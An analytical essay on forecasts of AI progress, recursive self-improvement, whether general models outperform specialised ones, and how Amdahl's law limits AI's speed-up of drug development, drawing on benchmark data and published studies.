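Later estimates of the doubling time are close to four months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives 4.2 months for METR's 80 per cent horizon. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* gives 4 to 4.5 months, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives roughly four. These rates are nearly the same as METR's rate since 2023 and slower than its rate since 2024. The methods differ too much to show that growth has slowed, but the estimates don't suggest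 that it is still speeding up.

METR can no longer measure the best models well. It estimates the task length, in human working time, at which a model's success rate drops to 50 per cent. In the spring of 2026 it put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and it calls any value above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. To find the 50 per cent point, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR measured human times for five of those and estimated the rest.

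Even estimates below 16 hours are very uncertain. The confidence interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, a range of about two doublings, or six months of progress at the fastest rate. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing a modelling mistake had cut its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. This matters less, because it equals only about a month of progress at the fastest rate. But METR also warned that its results were becoming more sensitive to modelling choices.

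Some abilities have improved much faster than forecasters expected. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (September 2026) tested OpenAI's latest model on problems it had to answer without writing out its reasoning first. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that time horizons on such problems could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. They now estimate that Astra's time horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra solves nearly all their tasks, but even the bottom of their wider range, 8 minutes, is above their 2028 forecast.

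### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many standard tests (benchmarks) into one score. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that after April 2024 the best score rose by about 15 points a year, roughly 90 per cent faster than before. A later Epoch analysis, with data up to September 2026, found a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024, so growth has been steady since that one increase in pace.

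The index rises in a straight line while the inputs behind it grow exponentially. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate from Epoch's data that the index rises about 6.5 points when training computing power increases 2.72 times, or about 4.5 points per doubling. A gain of 14 or 15 points is therefore what a developer would get from nine or ten times as much computing power.

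Those inputs are training compute, which has grown four- to fivefold a year, and algorithmic efficiency. By one estimate, algorithmic efficiency triples every year, meaning that developers need only a third as much compute to reach the same capability. Together these rates would add 16 to 18 points a year to the index, slightly more than Epoch has observed. If training compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, the index would rise by only about 7 points a year.

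AI gains could slow sharply if compute runs short, even if AI research gets no harder. Cunningham and colleagues list shortages of power, capital and economic output as possible limits on compute. They also cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### When AI improves AI

AI systems could speed up AI gains by doing more of the research that makes the next systems more capable. This is usually called recursive self-improvement, but METR (2026) points out that some people use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for fully autonomous research or for faster-than-exponential growth.

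Cunningham and colleagues ask more narrowly whether acceleration would be self-sustaining, meaning that progress would keep getting faster even if the number of human researchers, the amount of computing power and other outside inputs stayed the same.

In the simplest case, AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and doubling the capability of AI software doubles the speed of research. Let $\rho$ be the number of times software capability doubles when the total amount of research done so far doubles. Progress accelerates if $\rho$ is above 1.

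With $\rho = 0.7$, each doubling of capability takes $2^{1/0.7} \approx 2.7$ times as much research as the one before. The AI researchers are only twice as fast, so the doubling takes 1.35 times as long. With $\rho = 1.2$, each doubling takes only 1.8 times as much research, so it takes 0.89 times as long. In general, each doubling takes $2^{1/\rho - 1}$ times as long as the previous one.

The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

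| Software capability | $\rho = 0.7$ | $\rho = 1$ | $\rho = 1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | month 6 | month 6 | month 6 |
| 4 times | month 14 | month 12 | month 11 |
| 8 times | month 25 | month 18 | month 16 |
| 16 times | month 40 | month 24 | month 20 |
| 32 times | month 59 | month 30 | month 24 |

After two doublings, the curves are still only three months apart. With returns of 1.2, the formula gives infinite capability in month 55, so returns would have to fall before then.

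Returns below 1 could still produce a burst of progress. Suppose that full automation suddenly adds so many AI researchers that the first doubling takes one month instead of six. With $\rho = 0.7$, each doubling takes longer than the last, and the seventh takes six months again. The first six doublings raise capability 64-fold in about 14 months, compared with three years at six months per doubling.

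### Estimates of the returns

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated the returns to research effort by comparing the speed of software progress with growth in the number of human researchers, its stand-in for effort. For large language models, one analysis found that training efficiency doubled every 8 months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. Another found that, at a given level of performance, the number of words a user could buy per dollar doubled about every 3.6 months. The first estimate leaves out improvements made after the main training, and the second includes the effects of cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Forethought settled on a doubling time of about six months.

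It concluded that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, which puts returns above 1. On that basis, the first systems able to fully automate AI research might produce far better ones within months, without new chips.

Forethought considered two obstacles to faster AI progress: a fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments researchers can run at once, and training a new model can take months. It thought AI could partly overcome both, because better algorithms also speed up experiments and training runs.

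Counting only people makes returns to research look higher if experiments also need more computing power each year, so Cunningham and colleagues count both. They assume that total effort triples every year, because staff at the leading developers grew two- to threefold a year and the stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. In the estimate they chose, algorithmic efficiency also triples every year, which makes returns exactly 1.

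This result depends heavily on which estimate of algorithmic progress is used. The collected estimates range from 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year, partly because some cover only the first stage of training. If effort triples each year, returns are 0.4 at the bottom of that range and 2.1 at the top.

So far, AI does only part of the research, so it also matters how much better AI helps. Cunningham and colleagues' condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

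$$\rho \times e \times 6.5 > 1$$

where $e$ is the proportional increase in research effort from a model that scores one ECI point higher, and 6.5 is the number of points gained when algorithmic efficiency increases 2.72 times. With returns of 1, $e$ has to be above about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so adopting it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15 per cent more productive.

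The actual figure is probably lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them four times as productive, which is a gain of about 9 per cent per point, compounded. To reach the threshold, AI would have had to make them about ten times as productive.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a METR survey from early 2026, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which would be a gain of only 2 to 4 per cent per point. Research also speeds up by less than people's tasks do, because it needs computing power as well as labour.

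But the threshold could be lower too. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, the threshold is only about 7 per cent, so 9 per cent would be enough. The benefit per point also seems to be rising, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In METR's note on the work, two of the researchers involved call the calibration "very loose" and do not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

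An acceleration could also stop early if AI improves only part of the process. Suppose training has two stages that each use half of the computing power. Even if AI eliminated the computing power needed for one stage, total efficiency would only double. Some better algorithms may also help only in larger training runs, which would have to wait for more chips. And AI might get better at AI research without getting equally better at the funder's medical problems.

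### What the laboratories report

AI developers report a large increase in how much AI contributes to their research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that the amount of code each engineer merged per day had risen about eightfold since 2024. In Anthropic's comparison, Claude's choices about what to do next in AI research were better than those of human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025.

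In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads", under human supervision. The share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August, although Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute spent on AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. That increase shows how much OpenAI values the help, but doesn't measure how much faster its research has become.

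Progress itself has sped up much less. Anthropic also reported in September that it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. The writer and technologist Ramez Naam interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026). The Epoch index has kept rising at about the same rate.

Both sets of figures can be right. If coding takes up 30 per cent of the work and becomes eight times as fast, the whole job becomes only 1.36 times as fast. Coding would have to take up 57 per cent of the work for the whole job to become twice as fast. Engineers may also merge more code because it has become easier to write, even if much of it adds little.

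AI could have contributed to progress even if the trend is steady. Research effort has had to grow about threefold a year to keep algorithms improving at a constant rate. If AI now provides some of that growth, the index might have slowed without it.

Ord doubts that self-improvement will lead to an explosion. In an interview with Wiblin recorded in July 2026, he contrasted Yudkowsky's early picture of a single program that repeatedly rewrites itself with today's situation, in which thousands of researchers work with AI systems that mainly write code and run simple experiments. He thinks coding may not be what limits progress, because researchers also have to choose experiments, notice which conceptual problems matter and invent new architectures.

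Ord thinks much depends on whether AI research is mostly hill climbing, in which researchers make small changes to existing designs and keep the ones that help. If it is, he thinks growth could be explosive, but if research needs rare new ideas, AI that is good at testing small changes will speed it up much less. Anthropic's comparison of research decisions is some evidence that AI is getting better at judgement as well as coding, but picking a good next step is easier than inventing a new approach.

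He also warns that a rising trend doesn't show how much progress is still needed. Until the twentieth century, mathematicians spent about half their time on numerical calculations. Machines took over that work, and later most of the algebra, without replacing mathematicians. AI can now prove some difficult theorems, but in July Ord saw no sign that it could invent a new branch of mathematics. Similarly, nobody knows what time horizon an AI system would need to do everything a researcher does.

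### Which curves remain possible

The evidence up to September 2026 best fits exponential growth at the faster rate seen since 2024. Growth could fall back towards its earlier rate if reinforcement learning has given a one-time boost or if training compute grows more slowly. It could accelerate if AI's contribution to research keeps rising. Capability shows no sign yet of levelling off, but a ceiling might not be visible until AI is close to it. A sudden jump is also possible, since Astra made one on problems without written reasoning.

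Forecasts of a sharp acceleration were fairly cautious until recently. Cunningham and colleagues cite an August 2025 study in which the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that growth in effective compute, which combines computing power and better algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster, a forecaster with a strong track record, gave 8 per cent. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without human help.

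Predicted dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can, vary even more. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* reports that in early 2025 Hassabis expected AGI in three to five years. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thought "a country of geniuses" in a data centre was quite likely within two to three years. The earliest of those dates is now months away.

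In July 2026, the community estimates on the forecasting site Metaculus were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives median forecasts for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, assuming it arrives before 2100.

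Some of this 22-year gap comes from different definitions. The institute's experts were forecasting AI that outperforms 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is much harder than being "weakly general". The institute has said recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Even an extremely intelligent system might not meet the stricter definition at once. Ord compares it to a brilliant graduate who would still start in an entry-level job. To run a large company, it would need experience, relationships and trust. He guesses that gaining these could take from six months to 20 years, depending on the job.

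## Whether broad AI training beats training for one task

Forecasts of AGI and indexes like Epoch's treat AI capability as something that rises in many fields together. A funder who waits for better general models is relying on this assumption, which could be wrong in two ways. A general system may stay worse at drug discovery than one built for it. And progress in the fields where developers train hardest, such as mathematics and coding, may do little for the fields they neglect.

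### A specialist and its general successor

The best-documented comparison comes from programming contests. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how the company adapted its general reasoning model o1 for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school pupils. The resulting system, o1-ioi, received extra reinforcement learning on hard programming problems. Engineers also wrote a procedure for choosing which answers to submit. It split each problem into its separately scored parts, generated 10,000 candidate programs for each part, grouped programs that behaved alike on test inputs, and ranked the groups.

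o1-ioi entered the live contest under the same rules as the pupils, with ten hours for six problems and up to 50 submissions per problem. It came in the 49th percentile. OpenAI later tried an early version of o3, its next general reasoning model, on the same problems. Nobody split the problems up for o3 or grouped its answers. The engineers took 1,024 attempts at each problem and submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation.

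| System | Submissions per problem | Points out of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi, random choice of answers | 50 | 156 |
| o1-ioi, hand-made selection (live result) | 50 | 213 |
| o1-ioi, no selection | 10,000 | 362.14 |
| o3, simple selection | 50 | 395.64 |

A gold medal required about 360 points. The specialist reached that score only under the relaxed limit, whereas o3 passed it under the limit for human contestants. Where answers were hard to check, o3 often wrote a slow but simple program and compared its results with those of the faster program it would submit, a check nobody had designed for it.

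The comparison is between a specialised model and a stronger general model from the next generation. o3 had much more training compute than o1 and more recent training data, and OpenAI didn't test a specialised version of it. The result therefore doesn't show that specialising was a mistake.

Ratings on Codeforces, a website for programming contests, come closer to a like-for-like comparison. o1 was rated 1673. Extra training on programming raised the rating to 1807, and the hand-made selection procedure raised it to 2214. Specialising added 541 points in total, 407 of them from the selection procedure. o3 reached 2724, 510 points higher still. Even the 541-point comparison isn't quite fair to o1, because the specialised model, o1-ioi, had more training.

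A specialist model can also serve as a pilot for a general one. In *o1-ioi and o3 in competitive programming*, Saengja, a former IOI medallist who has coached contestants, thinks o3 would not have happened if o1-ioi hadn't done well with 10,000 submissions, which suggested that the model could already produce good solutions given enough attempts. This is a guess about OpenAI's reasons, but it fits the scores.

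One olympiad is also a small sample. *LiveOIBench* (2025) covers 72 informatics contests, and GPT-5, a later general model, placed at about the 82nd percentile, below the best pupils.

### How long a specialist's lead lasts

Mathematics followed a similar course. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, two specialised Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of gold. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and some solutions took up to three days. A year later, general reasoning models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points, enough for gold, working in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit. Google had still given its model some help aimed at the contest, including a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems.

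In September 2025, the same two companies tried the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), which is for teams of university students. Willison (2025) quotes an OpenAI researcher who said that the company used general-purpose models and trained none of them specifically for the contest. OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems, the best human team solved 11, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10. GPT-5 solved 11 of OpenAI's 12, and an unreleased model solved the last one on its ninth submission. The claim that no model was trained specifically for the contest is weaker than it sounds, since the models had presumably been trained on many other programming problems.

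The quickest reversal came on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few example grids. In February 2026 a purpose-built system held the record at 72.9 per cent, but within days a general model, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, scored 84.6 per cent. The purpose-built system was itself a combination of methods built on top of an existing general model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

In all these cases the general model was newer. That makes them poor evidence about which kind of training is better, but it matters less to someone deciding whether to specialise now or wait. If other people will build the better general model anyway, it is a passive gain, and the useful question is how long a specialist would stay ahead of it. Suppose specialising multiplies capability at a task by $s$, and general models double their capability at that task every $d$ months. The lead then lasts

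$$L = d \log_2 s$$

If general models become twice as good every four months, a specialist that is twice as good as today's general models stays ahead for four months, and one that is ten times as good stays ahead for about 13 months. If a specialist takes six months to build, the one with the twofold lead isn't worth building, and the one with the tenfold lead is useful for about seven months. But the lead can last for as long as someone keeps paying to renew it if the same specialised methods can be reapplied to each new general model.

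### Where specialists still lead

AlphaFold 2, trained on roughly 170,000 known protein structures, won the 2020 round of the blind contest in predicting protein shapes by a wide margin. GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model trained on about four decades of weather records, beat the leading conventional forecast in 2023 on about 90 per cent of 1,380 measures. No general language model appears to have matched either kind of system at its own task by the autumn of 2026. General models more often use such systems as tools.

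The obvious difference is that the contests ask for proofs or programs, which are text like the data language models learn from, while a protein structure is a list of coordinates and a forecast is a set of maps. General models may catch up if developers train them on such data, but so far few developers have had much reason to.

Even here, breadth within a field has helped. AlphaFold 3 (2024) also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and small molecules, and its developers reported that it beat specialized tools at some of those tasks. Microsoft's weather model Aurora learned from over a million hours of varied atmospheric data before its developers adapted it to forecast air pollution, ocean waves and cyclone tracks. For the funder, "general" could therefore mean a model of all human biology, which is far broader than a model of one disease but far narrower than a chatbot.

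The software around a general model can matter as much as the model. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, scored GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, in which the player must work out unfamiliar games by playing them. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software. On the same day, it scored 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. OpenAI had fitted those features to its models rather than to the puzzles, but the difference shows that a "general" score can depend heavily on engineering that an ordinary user may not have.

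### What the bitter lesson covers

People often cite Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) as an argument against specialised AI. It draws on 70 years of research for examples where building in human knowledge of a field helped at first, but search and learning worked better as computing power got cheaper. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, for example, statistical methods beat programs that relied on knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract. The essay describes the same pattern in chess, Go and computer vision.

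Sutton's lesson compares human expertise with computation as sources of skill, not training for one task with training for many. AlphaGo Zero (2017) followed his advice completely, yet it could only play Go. It started with just the rules, learned by playing against itself, and won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

The programming results fit this reading. Engineers designed the selection procedure that gave o1-ioi most of its advantage, while o3 learned to do some of the same checking itself. Sutton expected computation to replace hand-made procedures like this one. His argument does not imply that extra training on programming problems would have been wasted on o3.

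### Scores that rise together

Models that are good at one thing tend to be good at most things, as we would expect if improvement in one field carries over to others. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank the same models, using a correlation that is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs of tests in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, such as mathematics and coding.

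Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found a similar pattern in a July 2026 snapshot of a public leaderboard, where the average correlation across twelve benchmarks was 0.79. Four of the twelve imitate paid professional work or tasks that need many steps and tools. Zhu predicted each of these four from a simple average of the other eleven, which accounted for 77 per cent of the differences between models. Predictions that allowed for three underlying abilities accounted for 81 per cent, but this advantage disappeared with some statistical methods. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor explained 75 per cent of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks, but warns that many benchmarks may be measuring the same thing.

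Some of the correlation between benchmark scores comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task. In Zhu's data, adjusting for release date cut the main factor's share of the common variation from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent. With only 96 complete sets of scores, that drop is uncertain and might be zero.

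The common factor may also be weakening. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that across four benchmarks this factor explained 92 per cent of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64 per cent among those released after September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Krakauer sees signs of growing specialisation. However, the 64 per cent figure comes from only four models, and by then the best models were close to full marks on several of the tests, so the remaining differences in those scores were mostly noise.

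Even a perfect correlation between scores in different fields wouldn't prove that skills transfer. A developer could train a model separately in ten unrelated fields and spend more on all ten every year. Each new model would beat the last in every field, so the scores would rise together even though no field had helped another. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calls this the "contingent" explanation, as opposed to the "deep" one, in which a single ability underlies everything. The paper gives AlphaGo, which could only play Go, as a case where AI looked contingent. Its example of AI looking deep is early language models, which beat specialised programs at many language tasks after only learning to predict web text.

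After the general factor, the next pattern in Epoch's data was that some models tended to be good at multi-step computer tasks but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The models that showed this pattern most strongly were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Epoch takes this as weak evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding and its models had not become equally good at mathematics.

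If capability is deep, research on the funder's diseases will benefit from whatever makes models better. If it is contingent, that research will benefit only if developers have a reason to train models on similar problems, which is less likely for a rare disease than for software. Epoch suggests testing models on something unusual that no developer has prepared for, but adds that outsiders don't know what the models saw in training.

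What a general factor can mean also depends on which tests are chosen. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that there are so many possible goals and environments that no single way of weighting them into one number is best. They conclude that an excellent score on one type of task doesn't justify assuming broad ability. Zhu's 77 per cent shows that scores on existing benchmarks predict one another, but it is much weaker evidence about work unlike any benchmark, such as running a clinical trial.

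### What training in mathematics does to other skills

Experiments can avoid the problem with correlations by training a model in one field and testing it in others. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 models tuned for reasoning and found that, for most of those that did well in mathematics, the gains did not carry over to other fields. They then trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems by different methods.

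Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers raised the model's score from 29.7 to 40.6 per cent on a coding test and from 42.6 to 57.7 per cent on a test of graduate-level science. Its ability to follow instructions hardly changed. A copy trained to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions improved almost as much in science, but its coding score fell to 21.9 per cent and its instruction-following score fell from 69.2 to 42.3. The training method can therefore determine whether a model's other skills improve or get worse.

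Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found less consistent results in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They used the same base model and mathematics problems from the same collection, and added a second model, Google's Gemma 3. The table shows averages of the changes they report, in percentage points.

| After reinforcement learning on mathematics | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Average change on 4 mathematics tests | +12.1 | +2.2 |
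| Average change on 14 other tests | +3.4 | +0.9 |
| The same without one reading test | +0.5 | −1.1 |

Almost all of the average gain outside mathematics comes from a reading comprehension test, on which Qwen's score rose from 12 to 54 per cent. Part of that rise may have come only from learning to give answers in the expected form. On the other tests, Qwen's gains and losses roughly cancelled out, and Gemma lost slightly more than it gained. The two models' scores often moved in opposite directions. Qwen got better at a planning test and worse at using tools, while Gemma did the reverse.

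The two studies also report different results for the same model. Qwen's instruction-following score rose by 0.8 points in Huan and colleagues' experiment and fell by 6.6 in Cheng and colleagues'. On the planning test, the model scored about 65 per cent after training in both studies, but its score before training was 10.7 per cent in one and 54.3 per cent in the other. Much of the apparent transfer in the study with the lower starting score may therefore depend on how the researchers tested the model before training.

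A small calculation shows why this matters to someone with many goals. If training in one field brings a gain of 1 there and $t$ in each of $n - 1$ others, the total gain is

$$G = 1 + (n-1)\,t$$

With twenty equally important goals, Qwen's average on all 14 other tests ($t \approx 0.28$) would make the total benefit about 6.4 times the gain in the trained field, so most of it would come from other fields. Without the reading test, the average falls to $t \approx 0.04$ and the total to about 1.7. If $t$ is below about −0.05, the losses elsewhere outweigh the gain. Nobody knows what $t$ is between mathematics and medicine.

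Cheng and colleagues also offer an explanation of when skills transfer. They suggest that reinforcement learning mostly changes how often a model uses strategies it already has. In an idealised version, training continues until only the strategies with the most support from similar training problems remain. The chance of choosing a strategy that works on a new problem is then

$$P_{\text{after}} = \frac{P_0(S \cap M)}{P_0(S)}$$

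- $P_0$ is how often the model chose a strategy before training.
- $S$ is the set of strategies that survive training.
- $M$ is the set of strategies that work on the new problem.

Suppose a model uses method A 50 per cent of the time, B 30 per cent and C 20 per cent. Training that favours A and B then raises its use of A to 62.5 per cent and eliminates its use of C. If only A works on a new problem, the model's success rate rises from 50 to 62.5 per cent. If only C works, the rate falls from 20 per cent to zero. On this account, whether training helps or harms performance on a new task depends on whether the task needs the methods that the training favoured.

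Real training is less extreme, but it does seem to narrow the range of methods a model uses. In 16 attempts at each question, the model used an average of 3.24 different methods before training and 2.66 after, although about 13 per cent of the trained model's answers used a method that hadn't appeared in the original model's attempts. On a 2024 mathematics competition, the share of questions the model solved at the first attempt doubled to 33 per cent, but the share it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts fell from 90 to 83 per cent, a difference of only two questions out of 30.

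Transfer also depends on what a model learned earlier. According to *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), training in other fields helps with mathematics, coding and science, but helps little with logic puzzles, simulation or reading tables, which are rarer in the text that models first learn from. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), data from any of four fields likewise improved mathematics, while logic and puzzles improved mainly with their own data. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), practice at games raised a small model's algebra score by 21.8 per cent, even though the model remained poor at games. Mathematics seems to improve with almost any practice, so it is a misleading example of how easily skills spread.

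### Skills that nobody has recorded

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, takes this much further. He accepts that AI may soon do all of AI research, but denies that this would quickly produce superintelligence in every field. He argues that most skills need practice, and that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most things.

Reed's main reason is that writing about a task is different from a record of someone doing it. Code is an exception because the text is the work itself. For raising investment or negotiating with an armed group, most of the available text is advice and commentary, and learning from that is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Reed guesses that if the internet had never existed, the same progress in AI coding would have taken tens of billions of hours of human work, and he thinks most tasks are in that position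 today.

Reed cites a company that sells training exercises for AI and describes each one as about a week's work by an engineer to fix one weakness in a leading model. He thinks developers wouldn't need to fix weaknesses one at a time if skills transferred easily.

The usual reply is that AI could learn far more from the same data. People become competent after seeing many fewer examples than a language model needs, so a better learning method might make scarce data sufficient. Reed answers that past gains seem to have come largely from better data, and that no improvement in efficiency helps if the relevant data don't exist. A model that needs a million examples could manage with a thousand if it learned a thousand times more efficiently, but it would still need some examples.

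This answer holds only where the data are missing. Medicine has many incomplete records of what researchers tried and what happened, so there is usually at least a little data on the funder's diseases, and better learning methods could help a lot. The transfer experiments also count against a strict version of Reed's claim, since models sometimes improved at coding or planning after training only on mathematics. But the gains were largest in fields that the models' earlier training data already covered heavily, as Reed would expect.

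Another reply is that AI could generate its own practice, as AlphaGo Zero did. Reed objects that an isolated AI couldn't tell whether it was really improving. The rules of Go determine who has won, but most benchmarks measure success imperfectly. He cites a finding that software project maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted on a well-known coding test. In business and politics, he adds, the data depend on how other people will react, which nobody can know in advance.

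One reader commented that the ability to generalise may not grow smoothly with training data. Small neural networks sometimes "grok" a problem, meaning that they suddenly generalise after a long period of seeming only to memorise. The reader expected that industries where AI is easy to introduce would provide enough experience for this to happen. Nobody knows where such a threshold would be for real work, so the objection raises only the possibility that Reed is wrong.

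If Reed is right, the case for collecting good data before better AI arrives is even stronger. A programme against one disease also produces records of failed experiments, which researchers rarely publish. By requiring researchers to keep those records in a usable form, the funder could make the programme useful for research on other diseases at little cost.

### The same dispute in 2008

Reed's disagreement with people who expect a rapid explosion repeats much of a debate between the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights into how intelligence works might let one small project get far ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson expected no single insight to give anyone a decisive lead, because he thought AI would improve as many groups built and shared modest tools and as systems accumulated large amounts of knowledge,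 much of it task-specific.

In 2017 Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo Zero supported his side of the debate with Hanson, because a fairly simple design had overtaken centuries of human Go knowledge in days. Hanson answered that success at one board game was weak evidence about the far wider range of tasks that matter.

One simple training method now produces systems that can write programs, prove theorems and summarise contracts, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. But those systems needed enormous amounts of human writing, several companies have stayed close in capability, and developers still pay for training exercises that target one weakness at a time, all of which is closer to Hanson's view. Epoch's deep and contingent explanations are roughly the same two positions applied to benchmark scores.

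### What a fair test would hold fixed

A fair test would train two copies of the same base model, one on the target task alone and the other on a mixture of tasks. Both would get the same total compute for training and for answering, and the same amount of data of similar quality. Developers would put equal effort into the software around each model. Researchers would test both on new problems from the target task and from other fields, and repeat the training to measure how much results vary by chance. The comparison of o1-ioi with o3 held only the contest problems fixed and, in one case, the number of submissions.

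The closest evidence comes from Cheng and colleagues, who trained one copy of Qwen on 48,000 mathematics problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems, for the same number of steps. The mixed copy was trained on about a tenth less mathematics, yet it improved by an average of 19 points on the four mathematics tests, compared with 12 for the mathematics-only copy. However, it declined more at using tools and following instructions. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning* also found that mixed training matched or beat training in a single field.

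Cheng and colleagues used small models and closely related fields, and they report only one run of each kind. Nobody has published the same test with a leading model and fields as far apart as coding and drug discovery.

Mixed training can beat specialist training on the specialist's own task because practice has diminishing returns. The mathematics-only copy went through its 48,000 problems about twice, and a third pass would probably have taught it less than new material. Adding other material helps once an hour spent on it improves performance on the target task more than another hour of practice on that task. For a task with millions of good examples, such as weather forecasting, that point may come late in training. A model for a rare disease with a few hundred recorded patients reaches it almost at once, so it should learn from the rest of medicine first and from those patients last.

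## What more intelligence cannot speed up

Even a model that had learned all of medicine would have to wait to see whether a new drug helps patients. When only part of a job gets faster, the rest limits how fast the whole can become. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this point in 1967 about machines that split a calculation among many processors, and engineers now call it Amdahl's law:

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

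- $f$ is the share of the original time that goes on the part that gets faster.
- $s$ is how many times as fast that part becomes.
- $S$ is how many times as fast the whole job becomes.

If half of the work becomes ten times as fast, the whole job becomes only 1.8 times as fast. Even if that half took no time at all, the whole job would be only twice as fast.

### Developing a drug

*How to improve R&D productivity* (2010), by Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly, gives typical lengths for the stages of drug development. The second column of the table lists them in years. The third assumes that AI makes the search for a candidate drug ten times as fast and changes nothing else. The last assumes that AI also halves the length of the safety tests, finds a drug so effective that one trial can replace phases II and III, and cuts a year from the regulator's review and the launch.

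| Stage | 2010 figures | Faster search | Faster search and shorter later stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and refining a candidate | 4.5 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Safety tests in cells and animals | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Phase I trial (safety in people) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Phase II trial (first signs of benefit) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Phase III trial (proof in many patients) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Review and launch | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
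| Total | 13.5 | 9.45 | 5.45 |

The faster search makes the whole process 1.4 times as fast, and even an instant search would make it only 1.5 times as fast. Shortening the later stages as well makes it about 2.5 times as fast. Most of the possible gain therefore depends on whether intelligence can change the trials.

Amdahl's law also takes the amount of work as given, although better thinking can avoid wasted work. In the Eli Lilly figures, 34 per cent of drugs that enter phase II pass it, and about 12 per cent of drugs that enter human trials reach the market. If better understanding of a disease doubled the phase II success rate, the number of drugs entering trials for each approval would fall from about 8.5 to 4.3. Each trial would take as long as before, but the funder would cure more diseases with the same money.

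### Amodei on the returns to intelligence

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) proposed treating intelligence as economists treat labour or capital. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and a project that lacks another input may gain little from more intelligence. Amodei called the extra benefit from being smarter the "marginal returns to intelligence" and listed five things that can limit it.

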